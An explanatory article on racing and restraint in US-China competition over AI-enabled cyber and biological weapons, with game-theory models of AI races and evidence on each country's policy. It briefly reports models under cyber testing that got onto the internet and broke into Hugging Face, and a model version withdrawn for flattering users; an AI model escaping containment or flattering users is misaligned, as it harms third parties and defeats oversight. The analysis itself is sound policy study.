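# Racing, first-mover advantage and restraint in state competition over AI-enabled weapons

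## Background: the weapons at issue and the basic terms

An AI-enabled weapon is one whose discovery, design or operation depends on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Examples range from anti-ship missiles that plan their own route around air defences to software that finds and exploits flaws in a rival's computer networks. States compete over such weapons because each wants the advantage they might bring and fears that a rival will have them first. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether that fear could lead to reckless development or war, and what might restrain leaders.

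Two hypothetical cases, one cyber and one biological, illustrate what analysts have in mind. Testifying before a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. He warned of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at breaking through an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy could not strike back in kind. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, using a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a global pandemic.

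AI could also change almost every other weapon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, comparable to the internal combustion engine, rather than a stand-alone superweapon. Even so, cyber and biological weapons dominate the discussion.

### Why cyber and biological weapons

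Biological and cyber weapons depend more on knowledge than on rare materials. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which are difficult and costly to produce. Harris counted only 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel in *Concluding Observations*, a comparison of how governments control nuclear, biological and information technology. Cyber weapons need no special materials or facilities, since computers are everywhere. Biological weapons fall in between. The members of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, restrict more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, but many of these items also have ordinary uses in medicine, research and farming. According to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, the materials for biological weapons are often on the open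 market, and the harder part is knowing how to turn them into a working weapon.

AI matters more for cyber and biological weapons than for nuclear ones because it can write code and answer questions about biology, but cannot supply enriched uranium. It may therefore ease the lack of expertise that has held back would-be makers of cyber and biological weapons. Other obstacles remain. Harris cautions that producing a biological agent and spreading it effectively is much harder than people generally believe, and that the most sophisticated cyber weapons are also difficult to make. Mitre also distinguishes knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction from actually building one, but adds that AI systems able to carry out tasks themselves may narrow the gap.

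Both kinds of weapon are also hard to observe. Nuclear programmes, by contrast, need large buildings, radioactive material and usually imported machinery. Brown and Friedman write that an advanced cyber warfare base could look from the outside much like a college dormitory. Biological work is almost as easy to hide, because a laboratory could use an AI model for drug discovery to design pathogens without any outward sign. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argued that the secrecy around biological weapons hinders verification, weakens deterrence and makes threats harder to assess. Secrecy weakens deterrence because a rival that doesn't know about a weapon may enter a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

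AI makes a state's capabilities even harder to see. Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter that AI has nothing like a missile count, since progress sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is somewhat more hopeful because the most advanced systems need specialised chips and very large data centres that outsiders can track. Both can be right, since a rival may be able to see a data centre and estimate its computing power without learning what it is being used for.

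Biological and cyber weapons differ sharply in their legal status and record of use. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed biological weapons since 1975, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that it lacks monitoring and enforcement, and some member states still suspect one another of developing the weapons or the means to make them. No treaty bans cyber weapons, and governments use them routinely. Harris lists an attack that disrupted government, media and banking websites in Estonia, another on the computers of Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. None of the attacks on her list killed anyone, which she thinks may partly explain why they led to no concerted effort at control. A government that wants to hold back in cyberspace therefore has no ban to follow and has to decide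 how far to limit something it already does.

### The rivals and the laboratories

The United States and China are the main rivals in nearly all of this literature. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is about these two countries and records that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Both have reason to care about the use of AI in cyber operations. Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations* cites the US cyber strategy of March 2026, which commits the government to adopting "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for both network defence and disruption. *Red Kraken*, an account of an exercise that CSIS, another Washington think tank, ran with members of Congress in July 2026, describes China as the world's most prolific state hacker. That is an American judgement, and Chinese analysts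 would presumably rank states differently.

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems. Brundage assumes that this will continue and that government agencies will typically get their most capable systems from the private sector. A capability of interest to a military may therefore appear first in a company's own testing. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI revealed an intrusion, which no government had ordered, in which models being tested on their cyber skills got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers.

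Companies complicate the rivalry between states. They have their own timetables and commercial motives, and Kreps worries that a corporate misstep could set off an escalation that no government intended. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, raises the possibility that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an American company's system. Brundage cites a RAND assessment that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their systems against sophisticated state attackers. If that remains true, a state's lead in AI could be shorter than the state believes, because a rival might steal the system instead of building its own.

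### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that could do the work of a competent programmer, a logistics planner and a laboratory analyst might qualify as AGI. If it regularly devised plans that the best human experts could not match or understand, it would be closer to superintelligence.

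The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more of a placeholder than a definition. He says there is no sensible way to discuss policy if analysts may assume that a machine can do anything physics allows. AGI is also hard to define, as the range of forecasts shows. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

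A state may not need AGI to gain a dangerous weapon, because a narrower system that excelled at finding software flaws could be enough. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a reasonable cost, before gaining wealth or influence, and that it could fail to turn AGI into either.

### Four ideas from strategy

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, either by threatening retaliation (punishment) or by protecting the target so well that an attack seems unlikely to succeed (denial). Fearon's example of punishment is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

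A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines are the usual example, because an attacker who destroyed every missile silo and airfield on land would still face the missiles at sea. When both sides have this ability, neither can expect to escape retaliation by striking first. Any technology that might make it possible to find the submarines, or to cut them off from their commanders, therefore causes concern.

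A security dilemma arises when what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe. In Kreps's account, which takes the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, states that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and build up their own forces in response. Suppose a government develops an AI system to find flaws in its own networks so that engineers can repair them. The same system could probably find flaws in a rival's networks, and the rival has no easy way of knowing which use the government intends.

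Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a cyberattack or an act of sabotage might remain secret, and a threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He adds that an attack small enough to conceal may also do less damage. With biological weapons, the first problem is establishing that there was an attack at all. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points out that some of these weapons could mimic natural disease.

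### Building, using and attacking

People debating AI-enabled weapons often conflate three decisions that a government can make separately: to build a weapon, to use it, and to attack a rival who is building one. According to Fearon, discussion begins with the fear that one state will get AGI first and dominate the others, then moves straight to whether to race, attack pre-emptively or seek arms control. That fear rests on the assumption that having the technology would make using it worthwhile, which Fearon disputes.

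Decisions to build a weapon and decisions to use it should be considered separately, because the fact that governments refrained from using a weapon is poor evidence that they would refrain from building it. Brundage notes that the Soviet Union violated the BWC by developing biological weapons. Yet Fearon finds that states have made little military use of such weapons, even where they appear to have invested heavily in research, and that scholars do not agree on why.

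People confuse the other two decisions, using a weapon and attacking a rival's programme, because one operation can involve both. In Stuxnet, for example, the attackers used a cyber weapon against a rival's nuclear programme. But a state could attack a rival's AI programme without having any AI-enabled weapon of its own. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers, and methods ranging from missile strikes to sabotage and assassination.

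These decisions also require different calculations. A government deciding whether to build a weapon has to guess what its rivals will build. Once it has the weapon, it must weigh what using it would achieve against the likely retaliation and the value of keeping it in reserve. A government considering an attack on a rival's programme needs to know how far the programme has come and whether the attack would stop it or only delay it. Restraint here means deciding not to build a weapon, use it or attack a rival's programme when the state could do so. A government may show restraint in one of these decisions but not in the others.

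### An invented example

Two fictional states, A and B, are hostile to each other, and both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. A private laboratory in State A completes an AI system that can break into the networks behind State B's power grid and military logistics faster than B's engineers can close the gaps, and A's government takes control of the system. State B is working on a similar system, which both countries' intelligence services expect to be ready in six months. Those six months are A's development lead, the time during which one state has a capability that its rival lacks. A could use the system at once, keep it in reserve or try to bargain with it. B could wait and finish its own system or try to damage A's laboratory and data centres before A acts.

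A real case would be less tidy than this example. CNAS divides US-China competition over AGI into phases: neither state has it, one is close, one has it, or both do. But it warns that these phases could blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between major powers to be short, and they think that doubt about the size of a lead would discourage dramatic moves. That is plausible for A, which might hesitate to risk a war on the basis of an estimated six-month lead. But the same doubt could encourage B to make such moves, since B does not know exactly what A's system can do and may fear that it is more powerful than it really is.

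## What makes a competition a race, and whether the United States and China are in one

A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and gives up some caution to do so. Ordinary technological rivalry lacks at least one of these features. Two countries that compete to sell batteries would each want better batteries even if the other left the market, and neither has to skip a fire test to keep selling them. If one started selling untested batteries because it expected the other to launch first, the rivalry would become a race.

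An arms build-up is any growth in the number or quality of a state's weapons. A government may expand its arsenal slowly, to satisfy its generals or to guard against a third country, without racing anyone. A security dilemma can cause a race but does not have to. A state alarmed by its rival's defences may hurry to match them, but it may also negotiate or fortify what it has. A race can also start without a security dilemma, when a state wants to dominate its neighbours and everyone understands its intentions.

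Whether a state would slow down if it were sure its rival would too depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory offers a simple way to set out these rankings.

### Four games

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or speed up development of an AI-enabled weapon. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell below, the first number is State 1's ranking and the second is State 2's.

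In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to speed up alone and least wants to hold back alone, but both prefer joint restraint to a race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 speeds up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State 1 does better by speeding up, whether State 2 holds back (4 instead of 3) or speeds up (2 instead of 1). The same is true for State 2, so both speed up and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

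The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or chase hares separately. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry.

| Stag hunt | State 2 holds back | State 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State 1 speeds up | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each state prefers joint restraint even to a lead, perhaps because it fears losing control of a weapon built in a hurry. It will hold back as long as it expects the other to. If it expects the other to speed up, it will do the same, since its payoff is 2 if both speed up and 1 if it holds back alone.

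In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The worst outcome is that neither swerves.

| Chicken | State 2 holds back | State 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| State 1 speeds up | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state that is sure its rival will speed up does better to hold back, so each state tries to convince the other that it will speed up regardless.

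In deadlock, both states prefer a race to joint restraint, which leaves diplomats with nothing to negotiate.

| Deadlock | State 2 holds back | State 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 speeds up | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Politicians often say that their country must race because its rival will. In chicken this is bad advice, and in deadlock it is irrelevant, because both states want to race anyway. The claim makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where a state that holds back alone gets its worst outcome, but the right policy differs between the two games. In a stag hunt, trust is enough, because neither state wants to speed up once it is confident that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, trust alone makes no difference, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint will exploit it. Negotiators would have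 to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on inspections and on penalties heavy enough to deter cheating.

Trust may be hard to establish even in a stag hunt. A state that secretly plans to speed up still prefers its rival to hold back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise restraint it does not intend. The rival will therefore want evidence it can check.

### RAND's model of a race to AGI

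Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, asked which of these games describes competition over AGI. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. When either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, representing disasters such as losing control of the system, its misuse to create biological or cyber weapons, or a conflict between great powers.

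The table below gives one country's expected payoff in each case. The last two columns use invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.3 for x.

| What the countries do | Expected payoff | If c = 5 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| This country alone accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 77 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 65 | 50 |
| The other country alone accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 53 | 38 |

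A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 12 in this example, but loses c to the shared danger. If c is below 12, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 12, each country prefers baseline as long as it trusts the other to choose it too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

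This result depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration is enough to incur the whole of c, so a country whose rival has already accelerated gains no safety by holding back. The study describes chicken as unrealistic because, in its model, the slower country would have to be more likely to win. But if c were 5 and a second accelerating country added another 15 to the cost, joining the race would bring 50, less than the 53 from staying out, and the game would be chicken. The study lists this kind of change among its possible extensions.

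The countries choose only once in this version, whereas real governments can change course. Repetition can make cooperation possible, but only if the players do not know which round will be the last. In a known final round of a prisoner's dilemma, neither player has later cooperation to lose, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

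AGI adds a complication, because its arrival ends the game. In the study's repeated version, each round passes without AGI with probability p, and the countries collect an interim return on the AI they have built so far. Each gets C if both choose baseline and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F, and one that stays at baseline alone gets E. If the countries have to stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

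((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the example with c at 5, the second bracket equals 7. If p is 0.5, C has to exceed F by more than 7, but if p is 0.9, a margin of about 0.8 is enough. Even that margin may be unrealistic, because it requires caution to yield more in the meantime than accelerating alone, and a country that releases products sooner would normally expect to earn more from them.

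Restraint is more likely when countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, both choose baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Suppose C is 2, D is 1 and F is 3, so that cheating brings a short-run gain. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average, and a country expects 88 from cooperating and 77 from cheating. If p is 0.1, AGI will probably arrive in the first round, and a country expects about 70 from cooperating and 76 from cheating. Other things being equal, a government therefore has less reason to hold back if it believes AGI is close.

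A threat of punishment also works only if a country can tell that its rival has cheated. Abraham and colleagues call for ways to verify commitments, and cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals recognised a common danger. The Convention is an awkward example because the Soviet Union violated it.

The model's assumptions may not hold when the prize is a weapon. It assumes that B is positive because even the loser benefits from adopting AGI, but a state may gain nothing from a rival's ability to break into its networks, and could lose a great deal. A lower B widens the gap between winning and losing, which makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely. The model also assumes that both countries agree about the size of the prize and the danger, and it is far from clear that Washington and Beijing do.

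### Evidence of a race on the American side

American leaders have described the competition with China as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation alongside President Trump's September 2026 declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House began by announcing a race for global dominance and promised economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem.

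Such statements show that the government wants to win, but a race also requires it to give up some caution. The best evidence on this point comes from a paper that disputes the idea of a race, *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). It quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI more widely and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. In the RAND model's terms, Hegseth was claiming that the gain from pulling ahead is larger than c, which is the condition for a prisoner's dilemma. Trump had also cancelled his predecessor's order requiring AI companies to report on safety.

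Some analysts accept that a race exists and conclude that the United States should try to extend its lead. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, considers the competition for AI dominance unavoidable and already under way. He thinks that Chinese diplomats are too uncooperative for agreements to achieve much, and that both countries would lower their standards if they were nearly equal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which the company hopes to secure through tighter export controls on AI chips. It argues that if Chinese laboratories were only just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

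A comfortable lead might well make the leader more careful, but it could also make the follower less careful, since a country two years behind has to take bigger risks to catch up. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors. Even Anthropic has reservations about the word "race", because it suggests a finish line. The company describes a continuing contest over the most capable models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political stability during the economic transition.

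Not all American policy fits the idea of a race. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. A government that put beating China above everything else would be unlikely to allow these sales.

### Evidence from China

Chinese leaders have said much less about AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than US companies. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

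Official Chinese documents largely support this account. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan commits the country only to "explore development paths" for AGI. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power in a single programme, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

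Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Transformer cites Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both argue that true AGI would have to interact with the physical world. A government that took their advice would have little reason to compete to train the largest language model.

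China may be staying out of the race because it lacks the resources to compete. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that China follows a different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and calls Chinese technologists' arguments against large language models self-serving. Chan agrees that a lack of chips and capital has pushed Chinese laboratories towards cheaper and more efficient models. A country that stays out of a race because it lacks the chips is not showing restraint. It is also unclear whether China is ahead in putting AI to use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a survey in which 56 percent of organisations in Greater China and 57 percent in North America used AI, although China had more than five times as many factory robots in 2024.

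China's economic plans are poor evidence of its plans for weapons. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, and Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys commercial models for offensive cyber operations. China could ignore AGI and still hurry to build a better cyber weapon, and it would have good reason to keep the effort secret.

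Another objection is that there are too many contests for the word "race" to make sense. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article by Colin Kahl, divides the competition into the most advanced models, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and military platforms. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but that lead does not automatically make the United States better at building robots. Kahl expects the two countries to lead in different areas. An earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. This is a good argument against a single race with a single winner, but the two countries could still act with reckless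 haste in one field, such as cyber weapons, while competing normally in others.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race altogether. They write that the space race had a clear end when astronauts reached the Moon, but that nothing comparable would settle the competition over AI. Knowledge also spreads too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. If leads are that short, the difference between A and B in the RAND model shrinks, and so does the reason to race. But governments act on the advantage they expect, so they may race even if the actual advantage turns out to be small.

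There is stronger evidence that the United States is racing than that China is. Senior US officials have said that they are hurrying because of China and that they will accept more risk to do so. The public record shows no equivalent Chinese decision about AGI, but China's military programmes remain largely hidden.

### Whether believing in a race can start one

Two governments that would both rather hold back may end up racing because each has misjudged the other. In the stag hunt version of the RAND model, where c is 20, a country does better to accelerate once it believes, whether or not it is right, that there is more than a 40 percent chance its rival will. The general threshold is 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. It rises with the shared danger, so two governments that take the danger seriously can tolerate more suspicion before they start to race.

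Several people with something to gain have encouraged the belief that the United States and China are in a race. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Such claims may be true, but the commercial interest behind them is a reason to look for independent evidence.

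The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He worked with the writer of the Transformer article on the research behind it, so the two should not count as independent sources. But Paul Scharre raised a similar worry in Foreign Affairs in 2019, arguing that the main danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country would fall behind.

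There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that hostile language from abroad weakens advocates of caution at home.

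American actions have had a clearer effect on China than American words. Chan says that chip export restrictions under the first Trump administration and then Biden shocked China's leaders into a drive for self-sufficiency, which he likens to the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that Chinese manufacturers remain far behind. Both accounts could be true, since Chan also says that China's ambitions long predated the controls and that the controls sped them up. If the drive succeeds, China will have the chips for a race to AGI, and its leaders will have to decide whether they want one.

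## Why states in a race accept more risk: the formal models

In the RAND model a country either accelerates or doesn't, and acceleration always brings the same danger. A real government can skip one safety test or all of them, and how many it skips may depend on how close its rival is. Other models are meant to capture this choice, and several build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The same reasoning applies to two states developing a dangerous weapon, provided finishing first brings a large advantage.

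### How a small lead produces a large risk

Each team in the model has a capability, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

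A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins. At 0.5, it considers a rival's success half as bad as a disaster, and at 1, equally bad.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can let it win and expect s(1 − e). The laggard can also overtake by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, in which case it expects almost s − Δ. It will stay behind as long as

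s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most its lead divided by enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues also find. The table shows what this means when enmity is 0.5.

| Leader's advantage | Highest safety level it can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

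With a lead of 0.2, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would tempt the laggard to overtake. The laggard's expected payoff would be 0.3 if it let the leader win, but nearly 0.4 if it raced ahead with a safety level just under 0.4. If the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore accepts a 60 percent risk of disaster to keep its rival behind, despite starting with the better programme. If enmity were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.8 with the same lead.

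These percentages depend on the model's scale, in which a team that abandons all precautions gains exactly one unit of capability, so they are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. Almost any team can win by cutting corners if µ is small, but if it is large, skill usually decides the race and recklessness gains little. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are likely to be closer together when more teams compete.

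### Whether it helps to know how the rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams in two races.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 and µ is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 and µ is 2 |
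|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate precautions, because none can tell whether it needs to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even two very strong teams will take fewer precautions if their capabilities are close.

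Complete ignorance is safest in both races, but it's hard to see how governments could achieve it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how difficult AI would be to build. Governments now have much more information. The practical question is whether rivals should know about each other, and the model gives no general answer because public information is safer in the first race and more dangerous in the second.

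Luck changes the result. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker performer a chance. The probability that State 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k is each state's capability minus its safety level and m is the decisiveness of the race. If State 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for something that works.

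More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Public information may show rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. On this account, openness would probably make a race for an entirely new weapon safer, but it could be harmful when two states are perfecting a weapon that both already understand.

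The development of the atomic bomb shows how not knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but they remained worried until after the first test. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the American government favoured speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

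### Kreps and Brundage on ambiguity and speed

Sarah Kreps considers ambiguity the main danger. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell what their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure about each other. Kreps would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival might interpret a blockade or a set of sanctions.

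Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem. His evidence counts against Kreps's preference for moving fast, though he does not answer her directly. He writes that AI companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the acceleration, but if they explained all of it, companies would fix more known faults before release.

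He also doubts that governments could adapt in time. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up communication channels between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Kreps worries partly about a different disaster from the one in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. She fears a war that starts because one government misjudges another, while their models deal with an accident involving the technology itself. The models also assume that each state knows how hostile the other is, so they can't be used to test her claim that uncertainty about intentions is dangerous. She may well be right about transparency, at least when the race isn't both close and decisive.

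Kreps's argument for speed is weaker. If rivals can observe each other's progress, slower development would bring the same benefits and leave more time for testing. If they can't, moving faster might shorten the period of ambiguity but would also give each side less time to notice its mistakes. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage. Her case for speed therefore depends on a degree of openness that a race makes harder to achieve.

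### When a state can wait

In the models described so far, each state chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. A state that deploys can choose between a powerful version and a weaker one that it understands better.

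In this model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it may gamble on a weapon it barely understands because it has no better chance of winning. The danger then falls once it has caught up.

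The model therefore only partly supports the worry that a long American lead would make China more reckless. Chinese leaders might instead see no point in rushing, depending on how they view the United States and how large the lead is.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose a government refuses to deploy a cyber weapon because it has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Researchers reduce the chance to 10 percent, and the government deploys it. The risk from the weapon has risen from zero to 10 percent, because the government would not have used the earlier version. A further reduction to 2 percent would lower the risk, since the government would have deployed the weapon anyway. Safety research is still worth doing, but a partial improvement may be worse than none if it persuades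 a cautious state to deploy.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) gives states the further option of sabotaging each other. In his model, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could sustain restraint.

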